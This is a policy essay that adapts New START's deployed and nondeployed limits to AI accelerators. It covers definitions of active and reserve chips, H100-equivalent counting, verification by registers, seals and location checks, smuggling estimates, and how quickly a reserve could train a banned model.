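New START could set separate limits of 700 and 800 because its definitions settled which launchers and bombers were deployed. A similar pair of caps on AI accelerators would need a way to tell chips in use from chips held back. On a simple definition, an accelerator is active if it is installed, powered and able to take work. A reserve accelerator is an inactive one that its owner holds and could use, such as a chip in a warehouse or in a rack without power.

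The treaty classified launchers by their contents, bombers by their location and test launchers by their purpose. Negotiators could try applying all three criteria to chips, but each gives odd results in ordinary cases.

### Chips with and without power

Under a content test, a chip would be active if it sat in a rack with electricity and a network connection. This would clearly include a chip in the middle of a training run and exclude a boxed chip in a warehouse.

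A chip that waits an hour between jobs is harder to classify, because it is idle but can start again immediately. If "active" meant "working", the count would change by the minute, and an owner could lower it by pausing jobs before an inspection. The definition therefore has to depend on whether the chip can take work. New START likewise counted unarmed bombers as deployed by default.

Chips are in reserve if their rack has everything it needs except power. A rack awaiting an electricity supply fits that description, and it may have to wait for a new substation. A rack that someone has switched off also fits, but it could be running in minutes. If switching racks off were enough to move their chips into reserve, an owner over the active limit could comply in an afternoon and switch them back on the next morning.

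The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that wants to halt work toward superintelligent AI, has drafted a treaty with a stricter standard. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out the full draft, which requires owners to power off their chips whenever monitors cannot rule out banned work. Inspectors then continually verify that the chips stay off. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) calls this a last resort because it gives up the income from running AI models. Both papers discuss shutdowns as a means of enforcement, but a verified shutdown would also be a good test of reserve status. A chip would be in reserve only if someone other than its owner could confirm that it was unable to run.

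Chips are a more natural thing to limit than the powered racks they run in, because electricity and buildings have many other uses and accelerators have few. Limiting chips would depart from New START, which did not limit missiles in storage. A chip needs a powered rack as a missile needs a launcher, so a literal copy of the treaty would cap powered rack space and ignore boxed chips.

### Chips in warehouses, in transit and abroad

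A location test would class chips in declared data centres as active and chips in declared warehouses as in reserve, so inspectors would not have to check every rack. It would count a rack still awaiting electricity as active, which overstates what the owner can do but gives the owner no advantage. Counting usable chips as in reserve is a more serious error, and it could happen if an owner ran power and network cables into a declared warehouse and used the chips there. A chip treaty could confine reserve chips to sites without enough electricity to run them, much as New START restricted where nondeployed bombers could be located.

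A chip in transit is at neither an active nor a reserve site. It cannot run while being shipped, so it belongs in the reserve, but either the sender or the recipient has to count it. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice of any transfer and approval from their proposed treaty's technical body. For a shipment abroad, the two governments would also arrange routing, custody and receipt with that body. The simplest rule would keep the chip in the sender's total until the recipient confirmed its arrival. A time limit on transit, like New START's 30 days for trips by empty mobile launchers, would help prevent owners from keeping chips out of inspectors' reach by constantly moving them.

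Under New START, each country permanently based its weapons only on its own territory. AI chips are often in a different country from their owner, and the developer renting them may be in a third. The research group Epoch AI publishes figures by both location and user. Its import data, summarised in *AI chips*, place 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates how much capacity five leading developers use, whoever owns it.

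The MIRI draft makes each government responsible for the chips within its jurisdiction. This avoids double counting and suits a limit meant to prevent break-out, because a government can seize chips on its own soil but cannot easily stop a foreign host from switching off chips elsewhere. A country at its limit could still rent more computing abroad. The draft would deal with this by monitoring what the host's chips do, which restricts their use rather than their number.

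### Training, serving users and spares

A purpose test has some appeal because most proposed agreements mainly concern training new models, but an inspector could not apply it by looking at the rack. The same accelerator can serve users in the afternoon and train a model overnight, and the switch requires only a change of software.

Scher and colleagues do point to one physical difference between training and serving users. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips, so low-bandwidth cables could confine a group of chips to serving. Like the American conversion of submarine launch tubes by removing their gas generators, this measure is reversible, because the owner could put the faster cables back.

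Spare chips are just as hard to classify. A spare in storage is in reserve on any reasonable definition. A spare in a live rack should count as active, whatever its owner calls it, because it can take over work when another chip fails. If classification depended only on the label, an owner could describe half a data centre as spares. New START's cap on training silos guarded against the same kind of relabelling.

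A chip that its first owner has retired may still be very useful to a buyer. The draft counts surplus, broken and decommissioned chips as working until officials certify their destruction. Resale in small lots is harder to control. Groups of chips with no more computing capacity or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used accelerator, may stay outside monitored facilities. A data centre selling 1,000 H100s in lots of up to 16 would need 63 lots. The draft prohibits splitting up a cluster to avoid monitoring and directs governments to make "reasonable efforts" to watch for buyers who reassemble one. Even so, a resale not meant to evade monitoring could turn a monitored reserve into scattered chips whose status nobody checks.

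| Case | By content | By location | By purpose | Most sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip idle for an hour in a live rack | Active | Active | Depends on the owner's label | Active |
| Rack awaiting electricity | Reserve | Active, if in a data centre | Depends on the owner's plans | Reserve, if inspectors can confirm it has no power |
| Chip in transit | Reserve | Neither | Unclear | Reserve, in the sender's total |
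| Retired chip sold on | Depends on the buyer | Depends on the buyer | Changes with the sale | In the total until destroyed |
| Chip owned abroad | Depends on its power supply | Depends on the site | Depends on the user | In the host country's total |

The content test is the best option, provided it starts from the presumption New START used for bombers. A chip would count as active unless its owner had declared it in reserve and inspectors could confirm that it had no usable power or network connection. The burden of proof would then fall on the owner, who knows the most about the chip and gains from the reserve label.

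### Counting chips of unequal power

New START counted each launcher and bomber as one, and its separate warhead limit made up for some of the differences between them. A plain count of accelerators would be much cruder. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even if Huawei had made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, those chips would have supplied only about 5 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's output that year.

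The usual way to count different chips together is in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing performance. Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives 15,824, the H100's "total processing performance", a measure that US export controls also use.

Google's TPUs (tensor processing units) illustrate the conversion. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s.

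- Third quarter: 2,000,000 ÷ 800,000 = 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip.
- Second quarter: shipments were about 485,000 chips with half the computing power, so 1,000,000 ÷ 485,000 ≈ 2.1 H100-equivalents per chip.

The average TPU therefore became about a fifth more powerful in three months. Under a cap on the number of chips, an owner could have increased its computing power by that much by replacing each second-quarter chip with a third-quarter one.

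Computing performance is only part of what makes a chip useful. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, so it counts as one H100-equivalent. Yet it can produce up to 1.9 times as much output as the H100 on one large language model, according to Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an investor's article that may have picked a favourable case. The MIRI draft partly allows for this by setting its threshold of 16 H100s in memory (1,280 gigabytes) as well as computing capacity. Eight H200s can hold a model that needs about 1,053 gigabytes, so each must have at least about 130. Ten of them therefore exceed the memory threshold, although they count as only ten H100-equivalents of computing.

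The draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if links of more than 25 gigabits per second join their servers, or if they work together over a network. US export controls treat connections between chips as part of a chip's performance. According to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025), the controls use four measures, which are total processing performance, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth.

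The choice of measure matters more each year. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index that combines raw computing speed with memory and communication between chips. On this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so agent capacity per unit of computing rose by about 77 per cent. Under a fixed cap in H100-equivalents, owners could keep replacing old chips with new ones and serve many more users or agents without exceeding the limit. A treaty could reduce the problem by scoring each chip on both computing and memory and counting the higher score, but its members would have to revise the formula as chip designs changed.

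The parties would also have to agree on the reference chip. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) compared production in B300-equivalents, a unit based on an Nvidia chip newer than the H100. He cited estimates of 6.89 million for the United States in 2026 and between 62,000 and 160,000 for Huawei. These figures would need to be converted before they could be compared with a total in H100-equivalents.

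### Evidence that reserves exist

The best-known evidence of idle accelerators comes from Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft. When an interviewer asked him in late 2025 about the chance of a surplus of computing capacity, he said the problem was power, and that without new sites near a power supply a company may have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". The fuller quotation in Redmond Magazine's *Generation AI* (2025) adds that this was "my problem today" and that he lacked "warm shells" for the chips. Techzine's *Satya Nadella* explains that these are empty data-centre buildings with power and other infrastructure already in place. A warm shell is thus similar to an empty silo.

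Nadella had some reason to blame electricity for the idle chips, since the alternative explanation was that his industry had bought too many. Still, it is awkward for a chief executive to admit that equipment his company paid for is sitting idle, which makes the remark more believable. The remark is good evidence that Microsoft had a reserve, but he didn't say how large it was.

Sales figures do not show how many chips are active and how many are in reserve. The estimates described in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) are of chips sold or shipped, so a chip in a distributor's warehouse can appear in the same total as one in a live rack. The world total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

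Comparing chips sold with the electricity available would be a good way to estimate the reserve, but it needs an electricity figure that isn't derived from chip sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the demand from all the chips it tracks at over 10 gigawatts. With the factor of 2.5 that Epoch AI uses elsewhere for cooling, networking and other overheads, the data centres would need more than 25 gigawatts. Both figures are based on sales and assume that every chip is running, so they show how much power the chips would need, not how much is available. An H100 draws 700 watts, or 1,750 with overheads, so each gigawatt of data-centre capacity that opened late would leave about 570,000 H100s idle.

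Some reserve is bound to exist even without a power shortage, because a chip takes time to get from the seller to a working rack. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months. At that rate, about 7 per cent of all the capacity ever sold was sold in the latest month, and about 20 per cent in the latest three months. If installation took one month, roughly 1.1 million of the 15 million H100-equivalents sold by January 2026 would have been in reserve, rising to about 3.1 million if it took three. These illustrative figures suggest that a fast-growing industry could have a large reserve without anyone planning one, though the reserve would shrink if sales slowed.

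Evidence of deliberate stockpiling is weaker. Barnett's warning that governments expecting a ban on advanced AI might store accelerators beforehand is only a prediction. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, but those chips are not necessarily idle. Feith testified that Chinese AI companies routinely complain of a shortage of computing power, and a company that is short of it has good reason to use any chips it can get. A government could keep a secret store despite such a shortage, but the public evidence does not show one.

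*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports from Epoch AI's data that researchers had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. It attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them known smaller companies. It also reports that Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing only 15 per cent of the chips, though Epoch had looked only for large facilities. For most chips, the public does not know which building they are in or whether they have power. None of these figures measures the reserve, because a chip may be in use or in storage whether or not its owner has been traced.

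### What published proposals count

Most proposed international limits on AI apply to the computing used to train a model. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four set numerical thresholds. The lowest would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and the two highest would ban those of more than 10²⁷. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would also ban the development of AI systems above a threshold of computing, although its title sounds like a limit on hardware.

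Two of the eight also limit processing speed, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations per second. Dividing by the speed of an H100 gives about 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. These limits presumably apply to chips working together, so a company could stay within them while owning several permitted clusters, or any number of chips still in boxes.

A stored chip adds nothing to a training total until somebody uses it, but then it can add a lot quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach their banned level of 10²⁴ operations in 1.2 days. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) makes a related point with an economic model of a pause in AI development. As computing capacity grows during the pause, a country that cheats can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, leaving others less time to respond. In one worked example, the agreement can hold only until about month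 19.

American export policy comes closer to a cap on all chips. A January 2026 rule tied sales to China to sales in the United States. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, calculated that the rule would let China buy up to 850,000 H200s, half the 1.7 million it assumed American customers had bought. In March the government was considering a further cap of 75,000 H200s for each Chinese company, with a similar AMD chip counting toward it, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). Such caps count chips when they are sold, whether the buyer installs or stores them. But they cover only one country's sales, not chips that the buyer makes at home or already has.

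Few published proposals deal directly with chips in storage. Only two of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include caps on chip production, which would slow the growth of a stockpile without limiting its size. The MIRI draft, one of the two, goes furthest. It would allow annual production limits expressly to prevent stockpiling that would shorten the time to a break-out. Its definition of a cluster also appears to cover a warehouse of boxed chips, because chips need only be in the same place to count as a cluster. Governments would have to move every such cluster into declared facilities and update a register of the chips every 90 days.

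However, the draft does not cap the number of chips a country may hold, and it has no separate limit on chips in use. The register must give each cluster's location, the type and quantity of its chips, their serial numbers where available and the connections between them, but it does not have to show which chips have power.

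## Checking a count of accelerators that are switched off

New START's total limit was easier to monitor by satellite than its deployed limit, but for accelerators, a total limit would be harder to monitor than a limit on active chips. A running data centre draws a lot of power and needs large cooling equipment, whereas a stored chip needs neither power nor cooling and fits in a crate.

Even running chips are hard to spot in small numbers. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. One automated classifier of satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and at 100,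 the facility fits inside a 12-metre container. At that density, 10,000 boxed chips would need at most 100 containers, and probably far fewer because chips in storage need no cooling.

Storage also avoids the main difficulties of running a secret data centre. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a hidden site on the seabed could in principle support a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents. However, large runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance, which is extremely difficult underwater, and satellite monitoring of fabrication yards and cable-laying ships would probably reveal the construction. A warehouse of boxed chips needs no power cable and almost no maintenance. To use the chips, the owner must move them to a powered site, but that site could be a declared data centre with room to spare.

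Most research on verifying AI agreements concerns how people use chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks that could each work independently. Three of them mainly observe running chips, using security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure things like power draw. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. The scheme is meant to account for large-scale use, which the paper defines as thousands of chips working for several months. A limit on holdings must also count chips that are switched off. The most useful part of the scheme for this is its proposal to verify the chain of custody by checking the locations and owners of random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction.

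### Counting chips at the factory

A count that starts at the factory includes a chip before anyone decides whether to install or store it. Such a count is also practical, because few companies make the essential parts. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that frontier accelerators need. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes that chip factories report their production volumes, specifications and sales to an international body, with regular and surprise audits.

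Memory makers could provide a second count. Each model of accelerator uses a known amount of memory, so inspectors could compare memory deliveries with reported chip output. If the factories had received far more memory than their reported output needed, they might have made unreported chips.

This works less well where the government itself wants to cheat. China makes some of its own accelerators, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) warns that governments may be able to make companies under their jurisdiction falsify records. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory that monitors cannot track. They think nobody could build a frontier chip factory in secret today, because it would be too large and complex.

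### Registers and random samples

Production records show how many chips exist, but knowing where they are requires a register. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register of chip locations, and six would track production. One of the eight, a 2025 report by Harack and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, includes both, along with factory inspections.

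*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) sketches a system similar to New START's. Every cutting-edge AI chip would have a unique identifier, and governments would report each chip's location. Governments could keep data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, storage facilities and elimination facilities, or in transit for a limited time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that makers, sellers and resellers also report each transfer.

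A register covers boxed chips as well as running ones, and inspectors could check it by picking serial numbers at random and asking to see those chips. If 1 per cent of the registered chips were missing, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. If half a per cent were missing, a sample of 600 would give the same chance. The sample sizes needed are almost the same for a register of one million chips as for one of twenty million, so even a small inspectorate could detect a large diversion.

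But the sample can only include registered chips, so somebody would first have to register the millions that owners already have. Baker and colleagues call this a challenge. Aarne and Petrie expect a census that uses the chip makers' records. Scher and colleagues would let international inspectors spot-check sales records, and think even classified government programmes probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

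An inspector also needs to confirm that a chip is the one on the list, since anyone can copy a printed serial number. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), modern AI chips each contain a unique cryptographic key that lets them prove their identity, a process called attestation. Attestation requires power, so inspectors could connect each sampled chip to a test machine for a few minutes.

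### Seals, cameras and power meters

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency puts seals on nuclear material and examines them on later visits to detect undeclared movement or use. Inspectors could likewise count the chips in a declared store once, seal it, and then check the seals. This suits reserve chips better than active ones, because technicians have to open running racks for repairs.

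Baker and colleagues suggest two more of the agency's methods. Tamper-evident cameras could show whether anyone had moved the chips, and inspectors could check a building for hidden rooms during construction.

Electricity records cannot reveal an undeclared store, because stored chips use no power. Even a running data centre is hard to identify reliably this way. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of over 10,000 megawatts, so a steady load of 10 megawatts is not distinctive. A meter would be useful at a declared store, because if the building drew only enough power for its lights, nobody could be running thousands of accelerators there. But the meter would give the same reading if half the chips had gone missing, so inspectors would still need to count and seal them.

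Monitors would depend mainly on whistleblowers and signs of spending to find an undeclared store of accelerators. Baker and colleagues say a whistleblower programme's effectiveness depends partly on how many people take part in a violation. They count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, but a secret warehouse might need only a few drivers and guards. The spending may be harder to hide. A store of 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion at $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues use for an H100. An auditor might notice a company spending that much, though a government could perhaps conceal it in a military budget.

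### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server at a known place. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Checks from several servers give overlapping circles, and the chip must be in the overlap. Delaying the answer can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer.

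*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls the result an "alibi" because it can disprove a claimed location but cannot pinpoint the chip. That is often enough to tell whether a chip has left a country or region.

The check gives monitors no information about a chip that is switched off. A chip that does not respond may be in a declared warehouse, broken, or running on an isolated network in another country.

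The US Congress is moving toward requiring such checks, chiefly to stop smuggling. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location or monitor the inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill.

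The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster wants the act to pass and has nothing in writing from Nvidia, which did not confirm his account. But the company has since started to require tracking from some customers, which supports his claim.

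The act would allow facility inspections, company declarations or location signals. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes signals as the hardest option to evade and says a research centre found them to be the cheapest. Signals are therefore attractive for catching smuggled chips in use, but inspections would be better for a count that includes idle chips.

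Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software has the same limitation. It uses data from servers and the delay in their communications to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), so it works only if a server is running and connected. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the software at "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply. Nvidia had shipped about 7 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, so 100,000 is less than 1.5 per cent even of those. The company also plans to inspect customers' facilities after shipment,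 and those visits could cover chips that are switched off.

A more ambitious approach would make undeclared chips useless. Infobae reports that Foster plans to propose a law next year that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting. Baker and colleagues discuss a similar system in which chips slow down unless they regularly receive permission to run. If it worked, a government could not use hidden chips for long.

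Existing chips were not designed for this, and Baker and colleagues doubt the security of current hardware. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the protections of leading companies. Replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion, by the paper's calculation. A secret store would also give its owner time to try to break the chips' locks without inspectors seeing any sign of tampering.

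### The unexplained remainder

Inspectors could combine these records in a material balance, the kind of calculation that nuclear inspectors use for uranium and plutonium:

unexplained remainder = chips made − declared active − declared in reserve − declared destroyed

Comparing a company's imports with an inventory of its sites can show that chips are missing from the records, but not whether they were smuggled or stored. The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at the company's sites. That leaves about 50,000, which Epoch AI converts to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. They may have gone to China, and American prosecutors are investigating. But they may also have been in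 an uncatalogued warehouse, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were smuggled. Megaspeed says it complies with export laws.

Suppose the whole world's balance looked like this. All the figures are assumed, and each chip counts as one H100-equivalent.

| Entry | Chips | Share of production |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 20,000,000 | 100% |
| Declared active | 16,600,000 | 83% |
| Declared in reserve | 2,400,000 | 12% |
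| Declared destroyed after failure | 800,000 | 4% |
| Unexplained remainder | 200,000 | 1% |

A gap of 1 per cent is 200,000 chips, enough for 20 clusters of 10,000. Errors in the other rows could hide more. If the factories made 2 per cent more chips than they reported, the table would omit another 400,000. If only 3 per cent of chips had failed, and owners had falsely declared another 1 per cent destroyed, they would still have those 200,000 working chips. Neither error would change the gap, so inspectors would see only 200,000 chips missing when as many as 800,000 could be hidden.

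The false failures are easier to catch, because inspectors can ask to see each broken chip before its owner destroys it. Scher and colleagues' rule that a chip counts until officials certify its destruction would in effect require this. Unreported production is harder to catch, since there may be no record to check. Inspectors would need a production figure accurate to within half a per cent to rule out a single hidden cluster of 100,000 chips by this method.

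Public figures are much less accurate than that. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected its estimates of chip ownership after finding that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from a category for other owners. The mistake had added about a million H100-equivalents, or around 5 per cent, to the world total, even though nobody was trying to hide anything. Epoch AI also has to infer Nvidia's output largely from its revenue and estimated prices, whereas treaty inspectors would presumably have factory records.

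Chips are in one way easier to account for than nuclear material, because they are separate objects with serial numbers. Plutonium can stick to pipes, and measurements of it are never exact. If a register listed every chip, inspectors could identify each one that was unaccounted for and ask its last known owner about it. Such a register could also be far more accurate than today's estimates.

### Estimates of untracked chips

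Many chips have already left the normal records, mostly through smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, about 3 per cent of the world's stock. It made two estimates and combined them:

- **Diversion.** Epoch AI added up almost 300,000 H100-equivalents from indictments and press reports. It then adjusted for false or overstated allegations and for undetected cases, with a median assumption that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. This gave 530,000.
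- **Resale.** It multiplied the likely number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell, and added an allowance for chips that never pass through such sellers. This gave 700,000.

CNAS had earlier estimated smuggling in 2024 alone, and an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk extended that estimate to 2025.

| Estimate | What it covers | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
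| CNAS | Chips smuggled into China in 2024 | About 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Smuggled into China through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Smuggled into China through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Chips worldwide with no traceable owner | On the order of a million | None given |

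The three smuggling estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's resale estimate uses some of CNAS's assumptions about sellers. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure is a rough judgement about how many owners would remain unidentified after a more thorough search. They treat it as an approximate upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

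Customs records provide another kind of evidence, which can be used whether or not the chips have power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips at the average price in the largest American smuggling indictment, which involved roughly 80,000 chips worth $2.5 billion. This conversion is very rough, and some of the servers may not have contained AI chips. But a government would have to falsify its own customs records to defeat this method.

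These figures show how uncertain the first count in a treaty's register would be, though none of them is an estimate of idle chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if monitors tracked all new chips, they would need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement began. If the world's stock grew about 2.5-fold a year, as recent sales suggest, 660,000 missing H100-equivalents would fall from 3 per cent of the total to about half a per cent in two years. If a cap stopped this growth, the missing share would shrink only as the hidden chips failed or became obsolete.

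## Whether a total limit plus an active limit suits accelerators

The policies Koopmanschap and Barten found in eight proposals include no cap on how many chips a country may hold, so the case for pairing a total limit with an active limit is inferred from New START.

If a treaty limits only active accelerators, owners can stockpile inactive ones and switch them on quickly. A limit on all accelerators, active or not, limits how many they can add this way. Setting this total limit above the active limit leaves room for repairs and replacements.

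### How well the argument holds

Stockpiling chips is much more expensive than keeping empty silos. A silo can last for decades, whereas Scher and colleagues put the life cycle of an AI chip at a few years. Few companies would choose to store new chips that will be outdated before anyone uses them. But a chip that has already earned back its price costs almost nothing to keep, and every data centre upgrade produces thousands of them. A government that expected to leave the treaty might also accept the cost of storing new chips, as governments do with other military reserves. An active limit alone would probably not lead owners to stockpile the latest chips, but it would give them a reason to keep old ones.

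How quickly stockpiled chips can start work depends on where they are. A chip in a wired rack can start within minutes, but a boxed chip first needs a rack with power. Microsoft's idle chips show that a company can run out of powered racks before it runs out of chips. An owner can therefore put a warehouse of chips to use quickly only if it has spare power or can replace old chips with better ones from the warehouse.

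A total limit bounds the surge from reserves, but an owner can also take active chips off ordinary work and use them for training, much as a crew can add warheads to a missile already in its silo. If a country has a million active chips and 100,000 in reserve, the active ones could contribute ten times as much. Monitors would be watching the active chips, however, so a government that wanted to cheat in secret would prefer the reserve. A government willing to cheat openly would use everything it had, and Scher and colleagues concede that their methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones. The total limit still helps in that case because it caps the whole stock.

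The margin for repairs and replacements is awkward because a country could quickly exceed the active limit by the same amount. A rough calculation suggests the margin could be fairly small. Suppose chips last four years, so owners replace a quarter of them each year. If each new chip arrives two months before installation and each old one waits two months for disposal, the surplus averages 0.25 × 4/12, or about 8 per cent of the active stock. Another 2 per cent for spares makes 10 per cent, compared with 14 per cent under New START. A treaty could do without the margin by making owners dispose of each old chip before ordering its replacement, but then about 8 per cent of their racks would stand empty at any time.

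### What a reserve could train

Suppose a country has 100,000 H100-equivalents in reserve and connects them into a single cluster. If a training run achieves about 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed on 16-bit numbers, each chip contributes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

- Output per day: 100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.46 × 10²⁴ operations.
- Time for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations: 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3.46 × 10²⁴ ≈ 145 days.

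The run in this example uses 500 times the 10²⁴ operations at which the MIRI draft would ban training. The same chips would reach that threshold in about seven hours.

The answer depends on the assumed speed. Scher and colleagues assume that chips train with 8-bit numbers at half their rated speed, which they call "realistic but optimistic". At that rate, the larger run would take about 59 days instead of 145. Both figures exclude the time needed to install the chips and assume that no chips fail.

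Whether 145 days is a long time depends on how much warning the other side needs. Article XIV of New START required three months' notice of withdrawal. If a chip treaty had the same rule, a country that started training on the day it gave notice would be about 62 per cent finished after 90 days. It would need about 161,000 H100-equivalents to finish within that time. Negotiators could choose the margin by working backwards from the warning they want. If they wanted 180 days before anyone could complete such a run, the reserve would have to stay below about 80,000 H100-equivalents.

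Under a pair of limits, however, a country that used less of its active allowance could keep a larger reserve, as with New START's limits of 700 and 800. The table is based on an assumed active limit of 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and a total limit of 1,100,000.

| Active | Reserve allowed | Reserve it could lawfully switch on | Days for the reserve alone to finish the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 145 |
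| 900,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 | 72 |
| 700,000 | 400,000 | 300,000 | 36 |
| 500,000 | 600,000 | 500,000 | 24 |

A fall in demand for AI services could therefore give a country a reserve six times larger without it buying any chips. The larger reserve matters if monitors check only what the active chips are doing, because more of the stock then goes unmonitored. It makes no difference if the country breaks the treaty openly and puts every chip it owns into training, because in all four rows it would have 1,100,000 chips and would finish in about 13 days.

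### Capping chips or the places that run them

The 100,000 H100-equivalents in the example would need around 100 megawatts of powered space to train anything, by Koopmanschap and Barten's figures. Whether a treaty should cap powered space or the chips themselves depends on which corresponds to a New START launcher. The two comparisons below are inferences from how New START worked.

If the comparison is taken literally, a powered rack position corresponds to a launcher and a chip to a missile. New START did not cap spare missiles, so an agreement modeled on it would cap powered rack positions, perhaps measured in megawatts, and let owners store any number of chips.

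New START controlled spare missiles in other ways. The two sides agreed to track them, keep them away from deployment sites, and prohibit systems for "rapid reload", according to the Arms Control Association. The equivalent for chips would be a register of spares, storage well away from data centres, and a ban on keeping empty racks wired up ready for them.

Capping places has some appeal because large data centres are slow to build and hard to hide. The blog Continuations, which argues for a "coarse but verifiable" agreement, suggests that countries far behind in AI could be allowed to build more gigawatt data centres, which is close to giving each country an allowance of places.

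However, powered buildings have many other uses, so a government could build a cryptocurrency mine or an ordinary cloud data centre and later fill it with accelerators. Installing more efficient chips also raises a site's computing power. New START needed its warhead limit for a similar reason, since one missile can carry several warheads.

The other comparison treats the chip as the launcher and the AI model it runs as the missile. A chip is durable and can run one job after another, while models are so easy to copy that limiting copies would be hopeless. On this view, a treaty should cap chips, including idle ones, for the same reason that New START counted empty silos. The comparison is weakest on monitoring, because a boxed chip can be moved anywhere and is therefore harder to track than a silo.

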